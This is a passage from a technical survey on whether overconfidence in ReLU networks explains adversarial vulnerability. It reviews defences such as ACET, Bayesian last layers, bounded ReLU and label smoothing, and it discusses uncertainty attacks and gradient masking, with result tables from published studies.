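| Attacked image | (0, 10) | 0.99995 | (0, 2) | 0.881 | Second |
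| Input far from the data | (50, 0) | 1.00000 | (10, 0) | 0.99995 | First |

After the logits are divided by a temperature $T$, the attacked image keeps its wrong label. Its confidence equals that of the ordinary image both before and after scaling. With two classes, a temperature never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so it cannot help a user identify the attacked one. It doesn't hinder the attacker either, because it changes the size of the loss gradient at each pixel but not its sign, so FGSM produces the same altered image with or without the temperature.

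### Training for low confidence away from the data

Hein and colleagues addressed unfamiliar inputs by adding a second term to the training loss. It penalises the network's highest log-probability on random noise images $Z$, and on the worst image $u$ near each of them:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_Z\Bigl[\max_{\lVert u-Z\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \max_k\, \log p_k(u)\Bigr]$$

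Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) penalizes a network for making confident predictions on altered noise images, which make up half of each batch. The penalty is smallest when the network gives all classes equal probability. At each training step, ACET uses 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to search within 0.3 of each noise image for the image on which the network is most confident. A simpler version, CEDA, skips the search and uses the noise images unaltered. CEDA produced the CIFAR-10 network that was unsure about noise but fully confident on attacked images.

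The table gives test error and mean confidence. "Worst-case noise" means noise images that a longer, 200-step search adjusted to raise the confidence. Ordinary networks had a mean confidence of 1.000 on these images and at least 0.999 on attacked test images.

| Training data | Test error, ordinary | Test error, ACET | Worst-case noise, CEDA | Worst-case noise, ACET | Attacked test images, ACET |
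|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 0.66% | 0.102 | 0.162 | 0.854 |
| SVHN | 3.53% | 3.52% | 0.946 | 0.101 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.44% | 0.985 | 0.112 | 0.633 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 32.24% | 0.985 | 0.013 | 0.863 |

Outside MNIST, training on random noise alone lowered the network's confidence on the noise images but not on images close to them. The search lowered confidence on those nearby images too, with almost no increase in test error. The effect on real photographs varies. Under ACET, the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence fell from 0.800 to 0.263 on house numbers, but it stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100 images and rose slightly on classrooms, from 0.738 to 0.745.

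ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem about confidence far from the data applies to them. ACET raised the median factor by which noise had to grow before the network was 99.9% confident from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but did not change it on CIFAR-100. After Hein and colleagues brought the pixel values back into the permitted range, the networks still had confidence above 95% on 3.4% of the CIFAR-10 images and 50.2% of the SVHN images.

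Hein and colleagues were partly surprised that ACET lowered confidence on attacked test images, because it trains on altered noise and never on altered photographs. These attacks used PGD with a limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets. The figures are mean confidences, so they do not show how many images changed class. An attacked image with a confidence of 0.369 may well be misclassified, in which case the low confidence helps only if someone acts on it.

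### Averaging over last-layer weights

Ordinary training gives each weight a single value, even when many others would also fit the data. A Bayesian network keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that doing this for the last layer alone limits confidence far from the training data, at least when there are two classes.

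They start from a trained network and place a normal distribution over its last-layer weights, centred on the trained values $\mu$. The covariance $\Sigma$, which describes the spread, comes from the curvature of the training loss. If the loss rises steeply as a weight changes, the data pin that weight down and its spread is small. If the loss hardly changes, the spread is large. This procedure, a Laplace approximation, needs no retraining. Write $\phi(x)$ for the values that the earlier layers pass to the last one. The averaged prediction is then approximately a logistic function of

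$$z(x) = \frac{\mu \cdot \phi(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi(x)^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi(x)}}$$

The numerator is the ordinary lead of one class over the other. The denominator works like a temperature that differs from input to input and grows where the uncertain weights matter most. Far from the data, the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio levels off instead of rising without limit. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence can approach at most

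$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-b}}, \qquad b = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction of least spread. A classifier with one feature $\phi(x) = x$ and a mean weight of 2 shows how much depends on that variance.

| Input $x$ | Single weight | Variance 1 | Variance 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.845 | 0.677 |
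| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.954 | 0.689 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.690 |

With variance 1, the limit is still 0.961, so the guarantee rules out certainty but still allows high confidence. Raising the variance to 16 lowers the limit to 0.690, but also removes much of the confidence at $x = 1$, where there might be plenty of data. Kristiadi and colleagues face the same trade-off when they set the prior variance, which controls the spread. They choose the value that best combines accurate probabilities on held-out images with low confidence on uniform noise.

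The two-class experiments used the two classes in each dataset that were hardest to tell apart. They tested each network on its own test images and on noise images scaled up 100 times. All figures are mean confidences.

| Dataset | Test images, ordinary | Test images, Bayesian last layer | Scaled noise, ordinary | Scaled noise, temperature scaling | Scaled noise, Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
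| MNIST | 0.999 | 0.794 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.675 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.764 | 0.989 | 0.976 | 0.506 |
| SVHN | 0.994 | 0.807 | 0.988 | 0.959 | 0.512 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.535 |

The method came close to the ideal value of 0.5 on noise, but confidence on ordinary images fell by 19 to 28 points. On MNIST, this drop probably left confidence far below accuracy, making the classifier underconfident instead of overconfident.

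The results were less uniform with all the classes of each dataset, a case the theorem does not cover. On noise scaled up 2,000 times, the last-layer method lowered mean confidence from 0.987 to 0.174 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.995 to 0.059 for CIFAR-100, but left it at 0.999 for MNIST. A Laplace approximation over all the layers lowered the MNIST figure to 0.556, but took 151 seconds to classify the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer method and 1.2 for the ordinary network.

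Some confidence remains far from the data because the variance of the lead grows with the square of the distance, so its standard deviation grows only as fast as the lead itself. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a random component, equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU features, whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The denominator of $z(x)$ then grows faster than the numerator, so $z(x)$ shrinks towards zero and the two classes approach equal probability.

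None of this removes adversarial examples. In the two-class formula, the denominator is always positive, so $z(x)$ has the same sign as the ordinary lead and the predicted class never changes. Kristiadi and colleagues present this as an advantage because accuracy on ordinary images cannot fall, but it also means that any image that fools the original network fools the Bayesian version. The averaging could still make the network less confident in its error, but the guarantee concerns inputs far from the data, and adversarial images lie close to it.

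A Bayesian neural network has distributions over all its weights, so its predictions can vary. Grezes (2023), in *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, trained one on MNIST and counted an attack as successful only if it produced a wrong class with confidence above 0.5. No FGSM image succeeded until the permitted change exceeded 1/32 of the pixel range. The test was lenient because the attack took only one step and used gradients from an ordinary network with the same layout instead of the Bayesian network's own.

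### Bounded ReLU

Other proposals change the units inside the network. Zantedeschi and colleagues suspected that small changes to the input accumulate from layer to layer, and put a ceiling on each unit's output to stop them. The bounded ReLU is

$$f_t(x) = \min\bigl(t,\ \max(0, x)\bigr)$$

It behaves like an ordinary ReLU until its output reaches the ceiling $t$.

With ordinary ReLUs, the change in a network's output is at most $M\lVert\Delta x\rVert$, where $\Delta x$ is the change to the input and $M$ is the product of the largest amplification in each layer. Zantedeschi and colleagues give the limit $t\lVert\mathbf{1}\rVert$ for bounded units, where $t$ is the maximum output of each unit and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. This limit does not depend on the learned weights, and they argue that it makes the network more stable.

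The bound gives little protection against small perturbations, because it is the same for a change of one grey level as for a completely different image. It is also loose. For ten outputs and $t = 1$, it equals $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2 in the L2 norm, while two sets of softmax probabilities can differ by at most about 1.4. An attack could therefore replace certainty in the right class with certainty in a wrong one and stay well within the bound.

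Capping the units' outputs stops the logits from growing without limit, which solves part of the problem far from the training data. Confidence there can still be high, though. The earlier example with one input and two hidden units was almost certain of class B at $x = 8$. Capping both units at 4 leaves its predictions on the training range unchanged and fixes the logits at (4, 12) from $x = 6$ onwards, which still gives a confidence of 0.9997.

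Against FGSM, the effect depended on the architecture. Zantedeschi and colleagues attacked four MNIST networks with ε = 0.1 and measured robust accuracy.

| Network | ReLU | Bounded ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 73.88% | 87.74% |
| Network with a residual connection | 61.88% | 58.51% |

A bounded unit has zero gradient above its ceiling, so gradient masking could in principle explain the gain in the first row. The transfer results do not support that explanation, because images built against the other three networks did less damage to the bounded convolutional network than the white-box attack did. Its accuracy on those images stayed at 90% or more. But FGSM is the weakest of the standard attacks, and a 14-point gain against it may not hold against a stronger one.

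The ceiling added little to networks that Zantedeschi and colleagues had also trained on Gaussian noise. In one test, they increased the FGSM step until the prediction changed. The average change required, relative to the size of the image, rose from 0.440 to 0.471 with bounded units, but the reported accuracy fell from 73.96% to 69.56%. In transfer tests on CIFAR-10, the version with ordinary ReLUs was more accurate under all five attacks, by 1.7 to 4.3 points.

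### Finite Gaussian Neurons

Grezes designed a unit whose output falls to zero away from the training data. It multiplies the output of an ordinary unit by a Gaussian factor:

$$y = \varphi\Bigl(\sum_i w_i x_i\Bigr)\cdot g, \qquad g = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i (x_i - c_i)^2\Bigr)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the usual activation function, $c$ is the unit's centre and $\sigma$ sets its range. At a distance of $\sigma$ from the centre, $g$ is 0.37, and at $3\sigma$ it is about 0.0001. In later layers, the unit also multiplies $g$ by the largest Gaussian factor in the previous layer, so an input outside the range of every unit in the first layer produces zeros in every layer. When all ten logits are zero, softmax gives each class a probability of 0.1.

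Grezes converts an existing network to this design without retraining by keeping the network's weights and making $\sigma$ so large that $g$ stays close to 1 on the training data. Further training with a penalty on $\sigma^2$ then shrinks each unit's range. A radial basis function network also becomes less confident far from its training data, but it is hard to build with many layers and cannot reproduce an existing network in this way.

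The design worked as Grezes intended on random images. An ordinary MNIST network gave most of them a confidence above 0.5. After conversion and a single pass of retraining, the network gave nearly all of them the minimum of 0.1, while its accuracy on real digits stayed at about 97%. However, it behaved much like the ordinary network on handwritten letters and rejected only some of them. As with ACET, training lowered its confidence more reliably on noise than on images that resemble the training data.

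Grezes then attacked the networks, again counting only wrong answers with a confidence above 0.5.

| Task and attack | Result |
|---|---|
| MNIST digits, FGSM | Converted and briefly retrained networks about as vulnerable as the ordinary one at small ε, but immune at larger ε. A network with 100 passes of retraining and a heavy range penalty immune at every ε tested |
| Spoken words, Carlini-Wagner | Fewer successes than against the ordinary network, except for a converted network with 21 passes of retraining, which did worse |
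| Spoken words, PGD | As vulnerable as the ordinary network |

The most heavily retrained network was immune to FGSM only because it output all zeros for attacked digits, even at the smallest ε, which is a single step in an 8-bit image. This avoided confident errors, but the network also classified none of the attacked digits correctly. Robust accuracy would count these cases as failures, and anyone able to change the pixels by one step could make the network useless. Grezes does not explain why the network classifies new digits, and even blends of two digits, but not images very close to them.

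The spoken-word networks recognised 30 short commands with 84% to 86% test accuracy. They differ from the MNIST networks in data and architecture, so the table does not isolate the effect of a stronger attack. Still, PGD is essentially repeated FGSM, and every part of a Finite Gaussian Neuron's gradient contains the factor $g$, which can be close to zero. Some of the resistance to FGSM may therefore be gradient masking. Grezes concludes from the PGD result that changing the units will probably not be enough to stop adversarial attacks.

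### Refusing to answer

Lower confidence protects a user only if the system acts on it. The simplest rule is abstention, in which the classifier answers if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise refuses or passes the input to a person. Abstention can reduce ordinary errors. When Grezes let the Bayesian MNIST network reject any image for which no class had a median probability above 0.2, it rejected about 2% of the test images, and accuracy on the rest rose from about 97% to 98%. The rule cannot catch inputs far enough from the training data in a ReLU network, because the network's confidence on them approaches 1.

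An attacker who knows about the threshold can aim for an error that exceeds it. Suppose the correct class in a two-class network leads by 3, and each 0.01 increase in ε lets the attacker cut that lead by 1.

| ε | Lead of the correct class | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Correct | 0.953 |
| 0.03 | 0 | Tie | 0.5 |
| 0.04 | −1 | Wrong | 0.731 |
| 0.06 | −3 | Wrong | 0.953 |

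Without abstention, the attacker needs an ε just above 0.03. A confidence threshold of 0.9 for abstaining raises this to about 0.052. The attack remains possible because moving further in the same direction after the prediction changes keeps lowering the correct logit relative to the wrong one. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting for how far the wrong logit must exceed the correct one. Zantedeschi and colleagues set it to 2.3, which with two classes corresponds to a confidence of 0.909.

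Tests of ACET give some idea of how much a threshold can achieve. Hein and colleagues set the threshold low enough to accept 95% of unaltered test images, then measured the share of attacked images it also accepted.

| Training data | Ordinary network | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 78.2% |
| SVHN | 100% | 27.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 97.5% |

The confidence threshold is useless on ordinary networks, because they tend to assign higher confidence to attacked images than to real ones. ACET makes the threshold useful on SVHN and, to a lesser extent, on CIFAR-10. An adaptive attack that searched for errors above the threshold might get more misclassified images past it.

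### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

An attacker may also leave the prediction alone and change only the confidence. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues review several such attacks in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack raises confidence in wrong predictions and lowers it in correct ones, so that a system with a confidence threshold accepts the errors and rejects the correct answers. Zeng and colleagues make unfamiliar images look familiar. Lowering confidence in every prediction can also do damage, since a hospital that sends every doubtful case for more tests could soon have more cases than it can handle.

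Ledda and colleagues reduce these attacks to two operations. An over-confidence attack pushes the probability of the predicted class towards 1, and an under-confidence attack pushes all classes towards equal probability. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the prediction, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely. An image's uncertainty span is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can reach from it.

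They tested 23 networks that had undergone adversarial training, and argue that this training also protects the confidence. For two classes, suppose the true probability of the first class is $z$ and the attacker can shift the predicted probability by $\beta$. In their analysis the adversarial training loss is lowest when the network predicts

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1)$$

With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this gives 0.82. Adversarial training therefore tends to produce underconfident networks, so an attacker who wants high confidence has to raise it by more. The analysis assumes unlimited data and a fixed $\beta$, but the measurements are consistent with it: 21 of the 23 networks were underconfident before any attack.

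The attacks used 150 steps of PGD, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 for the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 4/255 for the eight ImageNet networks. After the over-confidence attack, five of the CIFAR-10 networks and four of the ImageNet networks were overconfident, by up to 28 percentage points. The others stayed underconfident, partly because of how underconfident they were before the attack. For example, the attack raised one CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 29 points below its accuracy to 21 points below.

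The average uncertainty span was between 0.34 and 0.92, out of a possible 2.30, for 14 of the CIFAR-10 networks. The remaining network had the smallest span, 0.15, but Ledda and colleagues mark this result as unreliable because the network's design is known to mask gradients. They compared robust and ordinary training directly on a different task, labelling every pixel of a photograph. There the span was 0.25 for an adversarially trained network and 2.64 for an ordinary one, out of a possible 3.04. The two networks also had different architectures, so training may not account for the whole difference.

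Ledda and colleagues also tried to disguise unfamiliar images as familiar ones, using ten CIFAR-100 classes that the CIFAR-10 networks were not trained on. Before the attack, a randomly chosen unfamiliar image had higher entropy than a randomly chosen familiar one 82% to 84% of the time across six networks. At an attack strength of 8/255, this fell to between 64% and 68% in five of them. In the sixth it fell from 84% to 35%, so the disguised images usually had lower entropy than real CIFAR-10 images.

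## Whether overconfidence explains adversarial vulnerability

ACET, Bayesian averaging and the redesigned units lowered confidence more reliably than they stopped attacks. Many researchers still suspect that overconfidence is part of what makes attacks possible. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, write that ordinary training produces models that are confident even on inputs from unfamiliar sources, and that adversarial examples "seem to leverage this weakness". Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

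1. Networks are confident in places where they have no training data.
2. Adversarial examples lie in such places.
3. A network with low confidence there would not be fooled.
4. Lowering a network's confidence in those places therefore makes it harder to attack.

### Testing the premises

The claim that classifiers are overconfident away from their training data is the best supported, because ReLU networks can be highly confident both on inputs far from that data and on photographs of unrelated subjects.

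*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) describes adversarial examples as lying off the set of natural images but right next to it. The theorem about distant inputs doesn't apply to points that close. A lack of training data at a particular point also can't be enough to explain an error there, because ordinary test images are missing from the training set too, and the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues classified 91% of them correctly.

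The premise about low confidence treats predicting the wrong class and predicting it confidently as the same failure. Robust accuracy counts an error made with confidence 0.51 the same as one made with confidence 0.99, and temperature scaling can change either confidence to the other without correcting the error. *CalCErt* (2026), which computes guaranteed limits on calibration error for medical image classifiers under attack, notes that a model may also keep the right class while its confidence becomes arbitrarily high or low.

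The conclusion could therefore mean that less confident networks make fewer *confident* errors under attack, which is nearly true by definition, or that they make fewer errors overall. Only the second meaning would explain adversarial vulnerability.

### The logit lead and the gradient

Shafahi and colleagues give a simple estimate of how large a perturbation must be to change the predicted class. Let $z_y$ be the logit of the correct class and $z_j$ that of another class. An attacker who shifts every input value by $\varepsilon$ in the most damaging direction closes the gap between them at a rate equal to the sum of the absolute differences between their gradients. If the network is roughly linear around the image, the gap reaches zero at

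$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert_1}$$

The numerator is the correct class's lead, which determines confidence when there are two classes. The denominator measures how fast an attacker can reduce that lead. The invented figures below show how the two interact.

| Two-class network | Lead | Confidence | Gradient difference | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
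| Original | 4 | 0.982 | 100 | 0.04 |
| All logits multiplied by 5 | 20 | Almost 1 | 500 | 0.04 |
| All logits divided by 4 | 1 | 0.731 | 25 | 0.04 |
| Smaller lead, much smaller gradients | 1 | 0.731 | 5 | 0.20 |

The top three networks range from moderately confident to almost certain, and all are equally easy to attack. The bottom network is as confident as the one above it but withstands a perturbation five times as large. Confidence alone is a poor guide to robustness, because rescaling the logits changes the top logit's lead over the runner-up and the gradients by the same factor.

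The estimate works well when perturbations are small. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, it predicted that 55.0% of images would be classified correctly under FGSM, and the measured accuracy was 55.6% to 56.2%. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, the estimate was much too low. It predicted 56.7% for an adversarially trained network that classified about 95% of images correctly.

### The images that small attacks overturn

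Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, blame adversarial examples on almost the opposite of overconfidence, an "inherent uncertainty" in the network's predictions. They measured adversarial error, the accuracy that a network loses to an attack, and found that for small perturbations it follows a power law:

$$\text{adversarial error} \approx A\,\varepsilon^{B}$$

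For FGSM and PGD, the exponent $B$ was between 0.9 and 1.3, so doubling a small ε roughly doubled the number of errors. This held for linear classifiers, for large ImageNet networks with and without adversarial training, and even for a network that had memorised randomly shuffled MNIST labels. Every ImageNet network tested lost 10 to 25 percentage points of accuracy at ε = 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is less than one grey level.

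Their explanation also starts from the lead of the top logit over the runner-up. If an attack of size ε reduces every lead by about $c\,\varepsilon$, where $c$ is a constant for the network, it changes the predicted class of images whose lead is below $c\,\varepsilon$. Cubuk and colleagues found that leads close to zero are about as common as slightly larger ones, so if 2% of images have a lead below 0.1, about 4% have a lead below 0.2. The error therefore grows in proportion to ε. In more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks below ε = 50 on the same scale, the runner-up became the top class.

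On this account, the smallest attacks succeed on images where the network is nearly undecided, and confident errors on unfamiliar inputs play no part. The account covers only small ε, and Cubuk and colleagues suspect a different mechanism at larger perturbations, where the error levels off.

They then tried to *raise* the network's confidence. They added a penalty on the entropy of its predictions, which rewards large leads:

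$$\text{new loss} = \text{old loss} - \lambda \sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With the penalty set to $\lambda = 4.5$, MNIST networks became more accurate under white-box attacks, including PGD, although one lost 0.8% in clean accuracy. If overconfidence caused vulnerability, the penalty should have made them less accurate under attack. However, it brought no significant improvement against black-box attacks, which don't use the defended model's gradients. That pattern is typical of gradient masking, so the experiment probably doesn't show whether confidence protects or harms a network.

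### The confidence of adversarially trained networks

The best evidence that overconfidence and adversarial vulnerability are linked comes from comparing robust networks with ordinary ones. Grabinski and colleagues collected 71 robust models from a public leaderboard, nearly all adversarially trained, and trained an ordinary counterpart for each architecture. They measured overconfidence as the mean confidence on wrong predictions, not as the gap between confidence and accuracy. The robust models were consistently less overconfident, even on clean images. Under PGD attacks, the ordinary CIFAR-10 models were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

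Lower overconfidence did not always mean better calibration on clean data. Grabinski and colleagues do report better calibration on CIFAR-10, with a mean calibration error of 0.19 for the robust models and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. But these figures can't be ECEs in the usual sense. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and overconfident at every level can have an ECE of at most 0.10, since its confidence cannot exceed 1. The robust models may still be better calibrated, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret.

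A correlation between low confidence and robustness could arise because low confidence makes networks robust or because training for robustness lowers confidence. The evidence favours the second explanation. Adversarial training makes the training examples harder, so the network gets more of them wrong, and cross-entropy then penalises large leads. Ledda and colleagues' analysis, in which an underconfident network does best under adversarial training, also supports this explanation. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 reduced both the leads and the gradients, but reduced the gradients much more. By their formula, the smaller leads alone would have made the networks easier to attack.

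Four of the models that Grabinski and colleagues examined had much lower confidence than the rest. They came from two unusual designs, an ensemble and a network that normalises its features and final weights, each trained both with and without adversarial training. The two with ordinary training were still not robust, so low confidence was not enough to protect them.

A confidence threshold separated right answers from wrong ones better in the robust models than in ordinary models, but this advantage largely disappeared under attacks unlike those used in training.

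### How extreme confidence hides adversarial examples

Experiments that change a network's confidence and then attack it have a further complication, because confidence affects whether standard attacks work at all. The gradient that FGSM and PGD follow is, as Croce and Hein write it out,

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

The first term directs the attack towards inputs with a lower logit for the correct class, and the others direct it towards inputs with higher logits for the wrong classes. When the network is almost certain of the right class, $1 - p_y$ and every $p_i$ are close to zero, and so is the gradient. In exact arithmetic, this would not weaken an attack that uses only the gradient's sign, but computers round. With two classes and standard 32-bit numbers, the two weights have the following values.

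| Lead of the correct class | Weight on the correct logit, $1-p_y$ | Weight on the wrong logit, $p_j$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.000000002 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 |

At a lead of 20, rounding has removed the part of the gradient that would lower the correct logit, and the attack works with the rest. At a lead of 110, rounding has removed the whole gradient. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image and the network appears perfectly robust, even though adversarial examples still exist. If the attacker divides the logits by 55, the lead drops to 2, the weights return to 0.119, and the attack works again. The resulting image also fools the original network.

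Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero for almost every input value. PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant. They also designed a loss that rescaling cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the loss doesn't change. AutoAttack uses a version of this loss.

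Defensive distillation is an early case in which extreme confidence was mistaken for robustness. It trains the network with its logits divided by a temperature, often 100, and removes the temperature afterwards. The network compensates during training by making its logits larger. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found that the average sum of the absolute logits rose from 5.8 to 482. The attack that distillation had defeated used the logits directly and treated all changes in them as equally important, an error that large logits magnified. Carlini and Wagner changed the attack to use the softmax output and divided the logits by 100 to stop the gradients from vanishing. The modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time on the distilled network, compared with 86% on an undefended one.

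### Changing only the temperature

The cleanest way to test whether overconfidence explains adversarial vulnerability is to change only a model's confidence. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) did this with text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They trained the language model DeBERTa to label film reviews as positive or negative, then divided its logits by a very small or very large temperature. Temperature never changes the prediction, so all versions have the same clean accuracy, 88.96%, and the same adversarial examples.

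They attacked each version with four standard methods. Three replace words and the fourth, DeepWordBug, alters characters. Such attacks typically try many edits and keep those that most reduce the probability of the correct class. If that probability barely moves, the search gets little information about which edits help. The table gives robust accuracy, along with the mean confidence on clean reviews.

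| Version | Confidence | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.08% | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Overconfident | 99.98% | 37.71% | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Overconfident, temperature corrected by the attacker | n/a | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% |
| Underconfident | 50.00007% | 31.21% | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% |
| Underconfident, temperature corrected by the attacker | n/a | 31.44% | 17.82% | 20.86% | 21.98% |

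Extreme overconfidence appeared to triple robust accuracy against two of the attacks. Extreme underconfidence had a much weaker effect, adding at most 12 points and nothing against BAE. Both gains were artefacts. The attacker showed this for the overconfident model by fitting a temperature to clean labelled reviews, building adversarial reviews on the rescaled model, and using them against the original. This worked less well on the underconfident model, where robust accuracy under DeepWordBug stayed at 31.52%. Searching directly for the temperature that made the attack most damaging solved the problem and gave the figures in the bottom row.

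Developers can produce this illusion by accident. Raina and colleagues tried a recent form of adversarial training that normalises the gradient at each step, and the model became almost 100% confident in its predictions. Its robust accuracy under TextFooler was 56.54%, but fell to 18.36% once they corrected the temperature. They traced the overconfidence to the normalisation, which had the same effect when they added it to ordinary training.

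Using a high temperature *during* training gave a smaller gain that remained after correction. With a temperature of 200, robust accuracy rose from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug, while clean accuracy fell by one point. This method pushes the logits of different classes further apart, so the result doesn't support the idea that networks become robust by losing confidence. Raina and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation to future work. It is unclear why their gain remained when defensive distillation, which also uses a high training temperature, failed. The two studies differ in the type of data, the attacks and the training labels.

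### Label smoothing and logit squeezing

Two inexpensive training methods reduce confidence directly. With $K$ classes and smoothing strength $\alpha$, the target probabilities in label smoothing are

$$t_y = 1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{K}, \qquad t_i = \frac{\alpha}{K} \ \text{ for every other class}$$

To match them, the correct class needs a lead of $\log(t_y/t_i)$ over each of the others. For ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the ideal confidence is 0.91 and the ideal lead about 4.5. For $\alpha = 0.9$, they are 0.19 and 0.75. Logit squeezing leaves the targets alone and penalises the size of the logits:

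$$\text{new loss} = \text{old loss} + \beta\,\lVert z \rVert$$

where $\lVert z \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared logits in a batch and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested label smoothing alone on CIFAR-10, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and ε = 8/255. They compared the network with one trained using Madry and colleagues' adversarial training method. All figures except those in the top row are robust accuracies.

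| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 18 restarts with different target classes | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD, 20 restarts from deliberately varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD images built on an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

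Better searches for adversarial examples remove nearly all of the robustness that label smoothing appears to provide under ordinary PGD. Under that attack, smoothing appears to beat adversarial training by a wide margin, with no extra computation and almost no loss of clean accuracy. Even the weaker attacks gave reason to doubt this robustness, since PGD succeeded less often with 20 steps than with 10. The transfer result is stronger evidence, because images built without any access to the smoothed network fooled it over 90% of the time, while a white-box attack on the network itself failed on three images out of four.

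A saturated softmax can't be the reason here, because a network with an ideal confidence of 0.19 is far from saturated. Fu and colleagues suggest that smoothing makes attacks settle on a poor direction, though they say they did not find the underlying cause. Smoothing can also make tests of adversarial training misleading. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) combined smoothing with training on FGSM examples and found that it masked the gradients. The paper also cites work by Pang and colleagues in which moderate smoothing improved adversarial training but too much reduced robustness.

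### Adding Gaussian noise

Shafahi and colleagues also found that these methods fail alone, but reported that they work well when combined with Gaussian noise in the training images. Their MNIST results at ε = 0.3 depended heavily on this combination. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
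| Label smoothing | 99.37% | 0.00% |
| Logit squeezing | 64.14% | 0.00% |
| Gaussian noise | 99.09% | 11.24% |
| Label smoothing and noise | 99.23% | 78.35% |
| Logit squeezing and noise | 99.21% | 79.13% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.20% |

By their measurements, smoothing without noise reduced both the leads and the gradients, and robustness got slightly worse. Smoothing with noise shrank the gradients far more than the leads, as adversarial training does. If that is right, the benefit came from the smaller gradients, and low confidence at most helped bring it about.

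On CIFAR-10, combining squeezing with noise seemed to work better than adversarial training. Under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255, one network trained this way had at least 49.73% robust accuracy, against 45.84% for an adversarially trained network. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 90.49% against 87.25%. Shafahi and colleagues checked for gradient masking. Accuracy fell to zero when they removed the limit on perturbation size, and plots of the loss around eight images showed no obvious irregularities. Nine random restarts reduced robust accuracy only from 52.3% to 49.86%. But 1,000 steps of PGD reduced it from 49.73% to 40.94%, and they concede that the adversarially trained network is more robust at this attack strength.

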